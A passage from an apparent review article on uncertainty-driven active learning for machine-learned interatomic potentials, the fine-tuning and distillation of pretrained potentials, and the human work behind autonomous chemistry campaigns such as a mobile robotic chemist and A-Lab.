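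The model also has a noise term. In a laboratory, noise is the scatter between repeated measurements, but repeating a DFT calculation gives practically the same answer. Here the noise term covers error from whatever the model can't represent, such as the influence of atoms beyond the cutoff. More data won't remove that error, so FLARE calls DFT when the epistemic uncertainty of any force exceeds a chosen multiple of the noise, usually one or two. Below that threshold, a new calculation would do little to make the model more accurate.

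In one test, Vandermause and colleagues simulated 32 aluminium atoms for 10 picoseconds and melted the crystal halfway through. FLARE made fewer than 50 DFT calls for the solid and fewer than 100 in total. The liquid was harder to model, so the fitted noise rose, and the uncertainty threshold for calling DFT rose with it. Without that adjustment, the liquid would probably have needed many more calls.

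Silver iodide was a harder test. Once it is hot enough, its silver ions flow through the solid almost like a liquid. FLARE trained during a 15-picosecond simulation of 48 atoms, with two temperature increases, and needed 39 DFT calls. Vandermause and colleagues then converted the model to a faster form and simulated 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of ten temperatures. The silver ions became much more mobile between 400 and 450 K. In experiments, the transition occurs at 420 K.

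The VASP scheme gets its error estimate from Bayesian linear regression. It stores a set of reference environments, each describing the surroundings of one atom, and predicts energies and forces by comparing new atoms with them. If the row vector $\boldsymbol\phi$ holds the similarities for one predicted quantity and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the fitted weights, the prediction is $\boldsymbol\phi\mathbf{w}$. Its variance is

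$$\sigma^2=\sigma_v^2+\boldsymbol\phi\,\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\boldsymbol\phi^{\top},\qquad \boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2}\mathbf{I}+\frac{1}{\sigma_v^2}\boldsymbol\Phi^{\top}\boldsymbol\Phi$$

Here $\boldsymbol\Phi$ stacks the similarity rows for all the training data, and $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty in the weights. Each DFT calculation adds rows to $\boldsymbol\Phi$, which reduces the uncertainty in the combinations of weights that those rows involve. An unfamiliar arrangement depends on combinations that the data barely constrain, so its variance is large. The program sets the noise variance $\sigma_v^2$ and the prior variance of the weights $\sigma_w^2$ by maximizing the marginal likelihood, as a Bayesian optimizer does with its length-scale.

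VASP can also set its own threshold. Just after a refit, it records the largest force uncertainty for the next arrangement. That arrangement closely resembles one the potential has just learned, so the uncertainty is about as low as the model can currently achieve. VASP uses the average of the last ten records as the threshold, but only if their standard deviation is below 20% of their mean. Jinnouchi and colleagues chose the 20% by trial.

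They tested the scheme by using it to calculate the melting points of aluminium, silicon, germanium, tin and magnesium oxide. For each, the program trained on the solid, the liquid and the boundary between them, and it skipped more than 99% of the DFT calculations. They then used extra DFT calculations to correct the melting points for the potential's remaining errors. For silicon, the correction was between 22 and 91 K.

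The choice of DFT version mattered far more. Each version approximates the behaviour of electrons differently, and the corrected melting point of silicon ranged from 1,172 K to 1,825 K depending on the version, compared with an experimental value of 1,685 K. Active learning can't fix this kind of error, because the potential is trained to reproduce whichever version supplied the training data. Choosing the version takes knowledge of quantum chemistry and of the material.

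### Disagreement within a committee

An ordinary neural network gives a prediction but no variance. The usual remedy is to train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random parameters. Many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well, so the networks end up with different ones. Their predictions agree near the training data, where they are constrained, and diverge elsewhere.

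DP-GEN is a program built on this idea. It normally trains four networks and measures their disagreement by

$$\epsilon=\max_i\sqrt{\left\langle\lVert \mathbf{F}_i-\langle\mathbf{F}_i\rangle\rVert^2\right\rangle}$$

where $\mathbf{F}_i$ is a network's predicted force on atom $i$ and the angle brackets mean an average over the networks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation*, use forces because a failure usually begins around one atom and hardly shows in the total energy. They take the largest disagreement for the same reason, since an average over all the atoms could hide it.

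The program then applies a lower and an upper limit. For copper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, set them at 0.05 and 0.20 eV/Å. Suppose the four networks disagree most about one atom, and only about its force in one direction:

| Four predicted forces (eV/Å) | Deviation | What DP-GEN does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.01 | Skips DFT because the prediction is good enough |
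| 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.11 | Marks the arrangement as a candidate for DFT |
| 1.0, 1.6, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.32 | Discards the arrangement |

The loop discards the arrangements on which the networks disagree most because, early in a campaign, poor potentials often push atoms unrealistically close together. A DFT calculation on such an arrangement would train the networks on something that never occurs. If a discarded arrangement is physically reasonable after all, a better potential will probably reach it again in a later round, with less disagreement.

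DP-GEN selects the arrangements it sends to DFT from a pool. In the copper campaign, it went through 25 million arrangements over 48 rounds and sent 7,646 of them to DFT. The finished potential reproduced DFT energies for copper in the diamond and simple cubic structures, which were not among the starting structures. In the 2018 study, on aluminium, magnesium and their alloys, the program sent 0.0044% of about 650 million arrangements to DFT, or roughly 29,000.

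Those potentials had to work over wide ranges of temperature, pressure or composition, which explains much of the difference from FLARE's 39 calls. Committees can work with less data. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a committee that Schran and colleagues trained on 814 reference calculations of water. It described the liquid, several forms of ice and the surface between water and air, including the quantum behaviour of the atomic nuclei. The average of the members' predictions was also more accurate than any one member's. However, every refit requires training several networks.

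### The extrapolation grade

Podryabinkin and Shapeev's test needs only one potential and no probabilities. It applies most simply to a potential whose energy is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from the positions of the atoms. If the potential has $m$ adjustable weights, the program keeps an active set of $m$ training arrangements and writes their features as the rows of a square matrix $\mathbf{A}$. For a new arrangement with features $\mathbf{b}$, it computes

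$$\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{A}^{-1},\qquad \gamma=\max_j|c_j|$$

The number $\gamma$ is the extrapolation grade. The entries of $\mathbf{c}$ are the weights for building the new arrangement out of the old ones. If the potential fits the active set exactly, its prediction for the new arrangement's energy is $c_1E_1+c_2E_2+\dots$, where $E_1, E_2, \dots$ are the DFT energies of the active set.

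For a potential with two features and two training environments, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $\mathbf{A}$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{c}$ equals $\mathbf{b}$. Novikov and colleagues typically use two thresholds. The program saves the arrangement for DFT when the grade exceeds about 2 and stops the simulation when the grade exceeds about 10.

| New environment | Predicted energy | Grade | Action |
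|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\,0.4)$ | $0.5E_1+0.4E_2$ | 0.5 | Accept the prediction |
| $(3,\,1)$ | $3E_1+E_2$ | 3 | Send for DFT, but let the run continue |
| $(12,\,0)$ | $12E_1$ | 12 | Stop the run |

The grade measures how much the potential magnifies errors. If $E_1$ is wrong by 1 millielectronvolt, the first prediction is off by half a millielectronvolt and the last by 12. Podryabinkin and Shapeev count a grade of up to 1 as interpolation and anything higher as extrapolation.

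Once DFT has supplied the energy of $(3,1)$, that environment replaces $(1,0)$ in the active set. The determinant of $\mathbf{A}$, which here is the area of the parallelogram that the two training environments span, grows from 1 to 3. Each replacement multiplies the determinant by the new environment's grade. Choosing data to maximize this determinant is called D-optimality. With the new active set, $(12,0)$ gives $\mathbf{c}=(4,-4)$, so its grade drops from 12 to 4. The simulation could now pass through that environment without stopping, although the program would still save it for DFT.

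As with the variance of a Gaussian process, the grade depends only on which arrangements are in the active set, not on their DFT energies. It still follows the real error fairly well. In a lithium simulation at 300 K, Podryabinkin and Shapeev found that for 95% of arrangements the force error lay between 0.04 and 0.22 eV/Å times the grade. For potentials that aren't simple weighted sums, the program replaces the features with the rate at which the energy changes with each parameter.

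Their main test compared the extrapolation grade with a fixed schedule for deciding when to add DFT calculations. They simulated 128 lithium atoms at the melting temperature and counted a run as failed if two atoms came within 1.5 ångströms of each other. With no further training, half the runs failed within about 15 picoseconds. Adding a DFT calculation every 100 steps raised this to 150 picoseconds and took 1,500 extra calculations. With the extrapolation grade, they simulated a total of 0.5 microseconds across many copies run in parallel, and no run failed. This took about 50 extra DFT calculations, five of them in the first 150 picoseconds.

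The comparison favored the fixed schedule in one way, because they left out its runs that failed within the first 5 picoseconds. But they called DFT every 100 steps, while the scheme that inspired the test called it every 30 steps and ran at a much lower temperature. More frequent calls would have made the schedule more reliable but taken more computation. "No failures" means only that the atoms stayed in physically possible positions, and the force errors come from separate tests.

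That earlier scheme, by Li, Kermode and De Vita, reduced the number of quantum-mechanical calculations by a factor of 30. It kept every result, whereas older methods discarded old data as the simulation moved on. But it called DFT on a schedule, and a program that calls DFT every 30 steps can't reduce the number of calculations by more than a factor of 30, however good its potential becomes. According to Vandermause and colleagues, the scheme needed those regular calls because its model's error estimate did not track the true error. A program that calls DFT only when an uncertainty test requires it doesn't have this limit, and can run for millions of steps without a call once its potential is well trained.

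Some simulations contain thousands of atoms, which makes a DFT calculation on the whole system impossible. For these, the program can grade each atom's surroundings separately. Chepkasov and colleagues describe how Hodapp and Shapeev simulated a dislocation, a line defect, moving through tungsten. Whenever the program found an unfamiliar region, it cut out about 100 atoms, rebuilt them as a small repeating cell and ran DFT on that. Training sets of 20 to 40 such cells were enough to calculate the stress needed to move the dislocation. The result, 2.29 gigapascals, was within the range of earlier DFT estimates. (Shapeev helped write the review as well as the lithium and tungsten studies.)

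### What people settle before the run

Once a run begins, the program can predict, test, call DFT, refit and resume without help. Vandermause and colleagues stress that FLARE trained potentials for five different materials with no human guidance during training. But people had made several choices for each material beforehand, and the same is true of the other programs:

| Program | When it calls DFT | Who sets the threshold | What else people choose |
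|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Epistemic uncertainty exceeds a multiple of the noise | The user picks the multiple and the program fits the noise | Cutoffs, pairs or triplets, environments added per call |
| VASP | Bayesian error exceeds a threshold | The program, by a rule its developers wrote | Kernel, descriptors, limit on reference environments |
| DP-GEN | Committee disagreement falls between two limits | The user sets both limits | Starting structures, temperatures, network size, learning rate |
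| MLIP | Extrapolation grade exceeds a threshold | The user, within recommended ranges | Number of features, cutoff, fitting weights, first snapshots |

Descriptors are the numbers that represent an atom's surroundings to the model. Developers usually design their general form, and users then adjust the details. For the empty site in aluminium, Vandermause and colleagues used only pairs of atoms, which made the simulation much faster and kept the errors low. For a single atom hopping across an aluminium surface, they found that triplets made the forces considerably more accurate. A user has to know both the physics and the model to make that choice. FLARE gives some help with the cutoff, because the fitted noise closely follows the real error as the cutoff changes, and a user can compare cutoffs by that one number.

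Users differ in how much they adjust. *Machine learned Force-Fields for an ab-initio Quality Description of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2023) set the maximum number of reference environments in VASP to 3,000 per element and left the other machine learning settings at their defaults, including the self-adjusting threshold. *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* (2023) used FLARE on gold surfaces and intervened more. It set the threshold manually, stopped the program from refitting its hyperparameters after the 20th DFT call, and changed the fitted noise for the energies by hand.

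The threshold can matter as much as the test. For lithium at 300 K, raising the grade threshold from 1 to 2 cut DFT calls from 3,712 to 873 with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 11 cut the calls to 397, but the worst force error more than doubled. Novikov and colleagues report that thresholds between about 1.1 and 5 for saving an arrangement, and between 3 and 20 for stopping the run, have worked for every material so far, but they advise users to run their own tests.

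Committee thresholds may be harder to guess. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, replayed 302 steps of a single water molecule for which they already had every reference force. They allowed a maximum error of 0.25 eV/Å and compared rules for when to call the reference method:

| Rule | Reference calls | Accepted forces over the limit |
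|---|---|---|
| Every fourth step | 76 | 21 of 226 |
| Committee disagreement, loose threshold | 72 | 70 of 230 |
| Committee disagreement, strict threshold | 112 | None |
| Committee disagreement, rescaled using errors measured so far | 75 | None |

With the loose threshold, the committee did worse than a fixed schedule that ignored uncertainty. Rescaling the committee's disagreement fixed this with about the same amount of computation. The test covered only one small molecule, but it shows why a default that works for one system may fail on another. A training set made of hard cases is also a biased sample of the conditions that will arise in the simulation.

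People also decide where the simulation will go. In the copper campaign, Zhang and colleagues supplied three crystal structures, distorted them at random and added surfaces, then planned simulations from 50 K to twice the melting point, at eight pressures up to 50,000 bar. An uncertainty test can judge only the arrangements that the simulation reaches. Chepkasov and colleagues give the example of acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. An ordinary simulation produced no jumps in half a nanosecond at 350 K, so the program could not learn about them. Kulichenko and colleagues added a force that pushed the atoms towards arrangements where their committee disagreed, and saw 90 jumps in the same time. Researchers had to invent this method before the program could take over part of the planning.

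For DP-GEN, a person (or lately a language-model agent) writes all these choices into a settings file, then starts the program with a single command. The program sends jobs to the supercomputer, collects the results, leaves out DFT calculations that did not converge and retrains the networks. If a job crashes, the program tries it up to three more times. After that the user has to step in, because the likely cause is a bad setting or an impossible arrangement of atoms, which resubmitting the job won't fix.

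## Do pretrained potentials end the need for refitting?

The programs described so far start with little or no data and fit a potential to one material. Developers of a pretrained potential instead fit it once, to a very large and varied set of reference calculations, and release it for download. If one such potential were accurate for every material and condition, an AI built for science could use it without ever training anything.

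### Training data and current accuracy

Most early training data came from relaxations, DFT runs that move a crystal's atoms toward lower energy until the forces on them almost vanish. The dataset behind the early potentials CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 holds about 1.58 million structures from the Materials Project, a public database. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained potentials of two designs, NequIP and Allegro, on up to 113 million structures. Most of these come from OMat24, a dataset that also includes crystals with randomly displaced atoms and snapshots of DFT simulations.

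The benchmark Matbench Discovery tests how well a potential identifies which of about 250,000 hypothetical crystals are stable according to DFT. Its F1 score combines the share of "stable" predictions that are right with the share of stable crystals that the potential finds, and 1 is perfect. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 0.57 to 0.935 in about three years. The leader in November 2026 was DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT, which has 99 million parameters. It also does well on thermal conductivity, which depends on fine details of the forces. Its error score for conductivity is 0.08, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the widely used MACE-MPA-0.

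Some unmodified potentials now match specialized ones. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a comparison of 26 pretrained potentials on defects in metals. The best one equalled or beat potentials trained for tungsten by active learning. But a general potential can still be less accurate than a specialized one. Meta's UMA-S-1.2 has 291 million parameters, and its training data included polymers. *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026) reports that a specialized polymer potential with 20 million parameters had 28% lower force errors than UMA-S-1.2 on the same polymer test.

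### Softening

Relaxations end at energy minima, so they supply many structures near the bottom of an energy valley and few from its steep sides. Potentials trained on these structures tend to predict valleys that are too shallow and forces that are too weak. Deng, Choi and colleagues found this in M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024). All three mostly underestimated the energies of surfaces and defects, where atoms have different neighbours from those in a perfect crystal.

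The pretrained potentials also underestimated the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a solid. Across 470 paths, the average error ranged from 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0 to 0.49 eV for M3GNet. The jump rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature a barrier 0.3 eV too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

Deng and colleagues measured softening by plotting predicted forces against DFT forces and fitting a straight line. A slope below 1 means the forces are too weak, and they found this for more than 90% of 1,000 compounds. Because much of the error is proportional, a single number can correct it:

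$$E_{\text{corrected}}=c\,E_{\text{predicted}},\qquad \mathbf{F}_{\text{corrected}}=c\,\mathbf{F}_{\text{predicted}}$$

For CHGNet on one lithium compound, fitting $c$ to a single DFT structure raised the slope from 0.86 to 0.97 and lowered the average force error from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining all the weights on ten structures lowered the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

By 2026, the largest potentials showed little softening on average. Kavanagh and colleagues found that their largest NequIP model predicted 98% of the DFT force on high-energy structures, while their smallest, trained on the same data, predicted only 86%. Softening therefore remains a risk for anyone who picks a small model to make a long simulation feasible.

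A potential that is accurate on average can also be inaccurate for a particular energy barrier. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how well pretrained potentials describe a sulfur atom jumping into an empty site in molybdenum disulfide. PET-OAM-XL, a potential with 720 million parameters, did best but still fell short of DFT accuracy.

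### Errors that remain in large models

Kavanagh and colleagues increased their training set from 10.5 million structures to 113 million and saw little improvement in predicting which crystals are stable. The new structures were mostly distortions of crystals already in the set, so they added little chemical variety. Prediction errors for compounds of vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron were 27 to 48 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, compared with an average of 19.7. One likely cause is that the datasets apply an electronic correction to these metals in oxides and fluorides but not in alloys. The potential then has to fit two incompatible sets of energies for the same element.

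Pretrained potentials are also subject to distribution shift, a mismatch with the training data like the one that made the solid-lithium potential fail on the liquid. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan found force errors 2 to 10 times larger for molecules much bigger than those in training, for atoms unusually close together, and for unfamiliar patterns of neighbours. *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested 13 pretrained potentials on zirconia in shapes from bulk crystal to nanowire. Even the lowest force error was above the usual targets for reliable dynamics. None of the 13 was the current Matbench leader, so newer models may do better.

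Low average errors can be as misleading for pretrained potentials as for those trained from scratch. In one benchmark that Chepkasov and colleagues cite, the energy error was 0.008 eV while the error in migration barriers was 0.74 eV, probably because few of the averaged structures lie near the top of a barrier. Tests on simple properties are not enough either. *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials* (2026) simulated copper under repeated loading. Its comparisons of equilibrium properties helped explain how the potentials differed in deformation, but not how the number of high-energy states changed after fatigue.

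### Fine-tuning step by step

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained potential on data from the material of interest. A typical run has five steps:

1. The user picks a potential whose training data cover similar chemistry.
2. A simulation with that potential, or with DFT, produces candidate arrangements of atoms.
3. DFT supplies energies and forces for a selection of them, usually a few hundred to a few thousand. The user shifts the energies so that their zero point matches the potential's.
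4. A program adjusts the pretrained weights to fit the new data. For CHGNet, Deng and colleagues used 100 passes through the data and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from 0.001 to 0.00001.
5. The user compares the result with DFT on arrangements kept out of training, and checks the property the simulation is meant to predict.

Chepkasov and colleagues review several tests of how much data fine-tuning saves. In one, on gold surfaces, fine-tuning on 40 arrangements matched or beat training from scratch on 2,000. Hänseroth and coworkers fine-tuned five pretrained potentials on seven materials with the same simple recipe, which cut average force errors by 81% to 89%. For phonons, the vibrations of a crystal, *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning to the material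 improved accuracy more than switching to a better pretrained potential.

The choice of arrangements still matters, and sometimes a loop finds better ones than a single pass. For the sulfur jump, Hänseroth and coworkers used MACE-MP-0 to generate 2,000 arrangements, ran DFT on them and fine-tuned once, but the fine-tuned potential did not reproduce the DFT barrier. Three rounds of generating, calculating and refitting did reproduce it, with only 600 DFT calculations. A single pass with 2,000 arrangements from the newer MACE-OMAT-0 also worked, so a better starting potential can replace some of the rounds.

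### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that the potential also uses for other materials, so it can ruin predictions that used to be good. This is catastrophic forgetting. Chepkasov and colleagues give figures from Hwang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a version of MACE-MP-0 on gold surfaces:

| Error | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Multi-head fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold surfaces (meV per atom) | 14.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
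| Original bulk crystals (meV per atom) | 11 | 302 | 27 |
| Surfaces of silver, copper, platinum and iridium (meV/Å²) | 27 | 88 | 16 |

Forgetting does little harm if the simulation contains only gold. It matters when a campaign moves from one composition to the next with the same potential, or when the simulation reaches atomic arrangements that only the original data covered.

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the fine-tuning. In the version that *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes, the program alternates between a small batch of new data and an equally large batch of old data. Multi-head replay also gives each dataset its own output layer, or head, on top of shared weights. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) writes the quantity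 to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{shared}},\theta_{\text{new}};D_{\text{new}})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta_{\text{shared}},\theta_{\text{old}};D_{\text{old}})$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures the misfit to one dataset $D$. The shared weights $\theta_{\text{shared}}$ have to serve both datasets, but the separate heads can absorb differences between their DFT settings. If the original DFT results are unavailable, the pretrained potential's own predictions can replace them. Hwang's multi-head run took about 100 times as long to train as plain fine-tuning.

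Another remedy is to freeze part of the network. Radova and colleagues froze the lower layers of MACE-MP and retrained the rest on hydrogen reacting with copper. With 664 DFT structures, the retrained potential matched one trained from scratch on all 3,376. But when they froze everything except the output layer, the potential did no better than one trained from scratch on small datasets. The user therefore must decide how much of the network to freeze. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the original data, instead of freezing some layers completely.

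### Fine-tuning while the simulation runs

On-the-fly learning needs an error estimate, and most pretrained potentials don't provide one. Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, obtained one by treating the weights as uncertain. Before any new data, their method assumes that the correct weights $\theta$ lie near the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, with a bell-curve spread of width $\sigma$. After DFT results $y_i$ for structures $x_i$, Bayes' theorem gives

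$$-\log p(\theta\mid D)=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)+\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The first term penalizes misfit to the new data. The second penalizes moving away from the pretrained weights, which limits overfitting when the dataset contains only a few structures. The program draws eight sets of weights from this distribution and uses the disagreement between the resulting networks as its uncertainty estimate.

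The raw disagreement between the networks can understate their errors. In one test, the real errors were about twice as large. The program therefore rescales the disagreement using the errors measured so far, as in the water-molecule test. It starts by assuming that the networks are overconfident, because otherwise an overconfident model would stop calling DFT and never collect the data needed to correct it. The program calls DFT whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that the energy error exceeds the user's limit.

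Rensmeyer and colleagues simulated an ethanol molecule for 10 picoseconds with an error limit of 0.5 kcal/mol. The run took 65 DFT calls, and the error exceeded the limit at three of them. On 150 random snapshots, the typical error was 0.14 kcal/mol, compared with 0.96 for the unmodified potential.

The method also corrected errors in the predicted physics. Lanthanum manganite has three distinct manganese–oxygen bond lengths at room temperature, which become roughly equal above about 750 K. Unmodified MACE-MP-0 predicted the high-temperature structure even at 300 K, while the fine-tuned version predicted both phases correctly. In calcium zirconium sulfide, the unmodified potential predicted proton jumps between sulfur atoms that were too far apart, which made the protons much too mobile. Fine-tuning with a loose limit of 15 kcal/mol took 31 DFT calls and removed most of the error. A limit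 of 5 kcal/mol took 285 calls and brought the jump distance into close agreement with DFT.

Some structures had large errors despite low predicted uncertainty. Rensmeyer and colleagues expect overconfidence whenever a simulation first reaches a new electronic structure, because the potential receives only the positions and types of the atoms.

The developers designed the method for chemists and materials scientists without a background in machine learning, who would mainly supply a starting structure and an error limit. They still had to choose $\sigma$ for each type of network, with values from 0.02 to 0.5. The same value then worked across different materials, so it could become a default.

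### Choosing data with a frozen model

A pretrained potential can also help choose its own training data without retraining. It has already learned to turn each atom's surroundings into features. Structures with similar features probably give similar information, so a program can group them and run DFT on one from each group.

Chepkasov and colleagues describe a program called DIRECT that chose training structures for titanium hydrides. It sorted 274,000 candidates into 954 groups using features from M3GNet, a pretrained potential, and 947 DFT calculations succeeded. A potential trained on these was within about 1 meV per atom of one that had taken 28 rounds of active learning and 2,077 structures. The hardest simulations still needed some active learning afterwards.

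The neural tangent kernel uses the network's weights to measure similarity:

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta E(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta E(x')$$

The kernel treats two structures as similar if a small change to the weights would change their predicted energies in the same way. A program can use this kernel in the variance formula of a Gaussian process to find the candidates whose energies are least certain given the existing data. On a set of chemical reactions, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues found that this kernel and a related one cut the rounds needed to reach a target energy error by an average of 38% compared with random selection. The approach avoids training a committee, but someone must still refit the potential on the new DFT data.

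### Distillation into a faster model

Large potentials are slow, and fine-tuning doesn't make them faster. Distillation trains a small "student" potential on the energies and forces that a large "teacher" potential predicts for many structures. Because these predictions replace DFT calculations, the student can have a much larger training set. Gardner (2025), in *Distillation of atomistic foundation models across architectures and chemical domains*, showed that distillation works across different network designs.

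For battery electrolytes, Chepkasov and colleagues fine-tuned MACE-MP-0 on about 200 DFT structures, then used this "teacher" model to label 2,000 more structures for training a faster "student" model. The student ran 20 times faster than the teacher in the same software. But for one electrolyte, its force error was only 11% lower than that of a small model trained directly on the 200 DFT structures, and its diffusion coefficient differed from the teacher's by 54%. The student therefore has to be tested separately on the property of interest, even if the teacher has already passed such a test.

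Pretrained potentials built for speed may make some distillation unnecessary. In a simulation of 10,000 copper atoms, Hänseroth and Dreßler's small ILMlip model ran 920 times faster than MACE-OMAT-0. But its thermal conductivity score of 0.63 was much worse than the leading model's 0.08, and they recommend fine-tuning when predictions of a property must be reliable.

### Where a fixed potential is enough

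An AI that never trains anything could already use a pretrained potential to screen hypothetical crystals, relax ordinary structures and generate candidates for DFT. In these tasks, a later DFT calculation can catch the important mistakes. A fixed potential may also be good enough for the final result if it has been tested against DFT on the same property in a similar material. Potentials still often need refitting for reaction and migration barriers, magnetic surfaces, unusual shapes and subtle phase changes. Deciding whether to refit in a particular case mostly takes knowledge of chemistry and a few reference calculations.

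When refitting is necessary, fine-tuning usually requires less machine learning knowledge than training from scratch. The potential's developers have already chosen the network and its features, and a standard recipe often works. Fine-tuning adds choices, such as which layers to freeze and how much old data to replay, but these can have defaults too.

A bad fit can be harder to diagnose, because the cause may lie in pretraining data that the user never handled. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of sodium-oxide electrolytes in which adding randomly selected structures improved a potential trained from scratch. Fine-tuning a pretrained potential on randomly selected structures left it worse than before, because of forgetting. In another case, fine-tuning on 127 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals of metal and organic parts) did not measurably improve predictions for the frameworks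 tested and worsened those for inorganic compounds. An operator who knew only how to run the procedure could easily have responded to either failure by adding more data of the same kind.

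## What have real campaigns done, and what was left to people?

Two of the best-known physical campaigns, both from before 2025, have detailed records of the work people did around the robots. One was a search for a better mixture, and the other was an attempt to make compounds new to that laboratory.

### Eight days with a mobile robot

In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) looked for a mixture that produces hydrogen from water under light. Their catalyst, a polymer called P10, needs a scavenger, which is a substance that gives up electrons so that the catalyst can keep working. The team listed scavengers from biological sources, and the robot tested each one with P10. Most produced little or no hydrogen, but the amino acid L-cysteine looked promising, so it went into the main search.

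That search had ten variables, including the amounts of P10, L-cysteine, a base and several dyes. A Bayesian optimizer proposed the mixtures in batches. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the starting ones, according to *A mobile robotic chemist*. The team then made the best mixture by hand and tested it under a lamp that imitates sunlight. It produced hydrogen 5.6 times as fast as the control mixture, close to the robot's measurement of 6.3 times.

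The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, carried vials between eight stations. It could drive to within about 10 millimetres of its target, but placing a vial reliably takes a precision of half a millimetre. At each station it therefore touched a fixed cube at six points to determine its own position to within 0.12 millimetres. It moved vials 4,816 times during the campaign.

Two of the 16 samples in each batch were controls that always followed the same recipe. The 82 control measurements scattered by about 9% around their average. They showed that the equipment was not drifting, and they also give a direct estimate of the noise for the surrogate.

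Burger and colleagues reported that the workflow took half a day of the researcher's time to set up and then ran without user input. That figure excludes restocking and repairs. An operator loaded vials and racks every few days, and the system sent a text message when supplies ran low. Eight cameras covered the stations, so the operator could often diagnose faults and restart the workflow remotely.

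The team logged every fault over four months and 5,201 samples. By the last month the fault rate had fallen to about one per 200 samples, which would mean three or four in a campaign of 688. In the first two months, dispensing liquids and sealing vials caused 60% of the time lost to errors, the mobile robot 17% and the gas chromatograph 15%. Engineers reduced the fault rate by adjusting the speed of the arm, improving the software and checking for badly formed glass vials.

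The log has categories for the dispensers, the robot, the chromatograph, the server, the lamp station, the loading stations and battery charging, but none for a badly fitted surrogate. A run of poor proposals would not have triggered an alarm, just as the red wells in the dye laboratory did not.

The Liverpool group has since applied the approach to process chemistry, where a company works out how to make a drug or pesticide in quantity. The University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* describes the 2026 system, in which a mobile robot serves equipment for synthesis, separation and analysis.

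### A-Lab's 17 days

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its attempt to make 57 compounds that DFT predicted to be stable or nearly so. The journal later corrected the paper, and the figures here are from the corrected version.

A program took compounds with no experimental entry from the Materials Project database, removed rare and toxic elements, and rejected anything that should react with air. This left 146 candidates. People picked the 57 whose ingredients were easy to get. For each target, the laboratory then worked through these steps:

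| Step | Method | Trained model involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose up to five first recipes | Find similar compounds among 33,343 published syntheses and borrow their ingredients | Yes, trained beforehand |
| Set the temperature | Predict it from published heating data | Yes, trained beforehand |
| Make the sample | Robots weigh, mix, heat for four hours and grind | No |
| Identify the product | A neural network recognises compounds in the X-ray pattern, and a second program checks the match | Yes, including a new network for each target's set of elements |
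| Choose follow-up recipes | Combine a log of observed reactions with computed reaction energies | Only a small learned correction to the energies |

The last step ran only if the target made up less than half of the product. It used an algorithm called ARROWS3, which relies on two ideas from solid-state chemistry. Powders tend to react two at a time, and a reaction stalls if the intermediate products leave little energy to form the target.

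One target was CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first ingredients formed two intermediates, iron phosphate and calcium phosphate, whose reaction to form the target releases only 8 meV per atom. ARROWS3 found a route through a different intermediate, for which this last step releases 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. The program also used the log to skip any recipe whose outcome it could work out from earlier reactions, which cut the number of recipes to search by up to 80% for some targets.

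The program chooses experiments using a list of observed reactions, which grew to 88 by the end of the campaign. Like Adam, it does this without a statistical surrogate. Designing the selection step took knowledge of how powders react.

A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of its 57 targets. Thirty of the 36 came from the first recipes, which the program predicted from the literature before it had any results. The closed loop then improved the yield of nine targets and accounted for the other six successes, where earlier recipes had produced nothing.

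A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 targets, and the results for another four were inconclusive. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17. The standard remedy is to regrind the product and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the algorithm did not have that option. People did this by hand and made two more targets.

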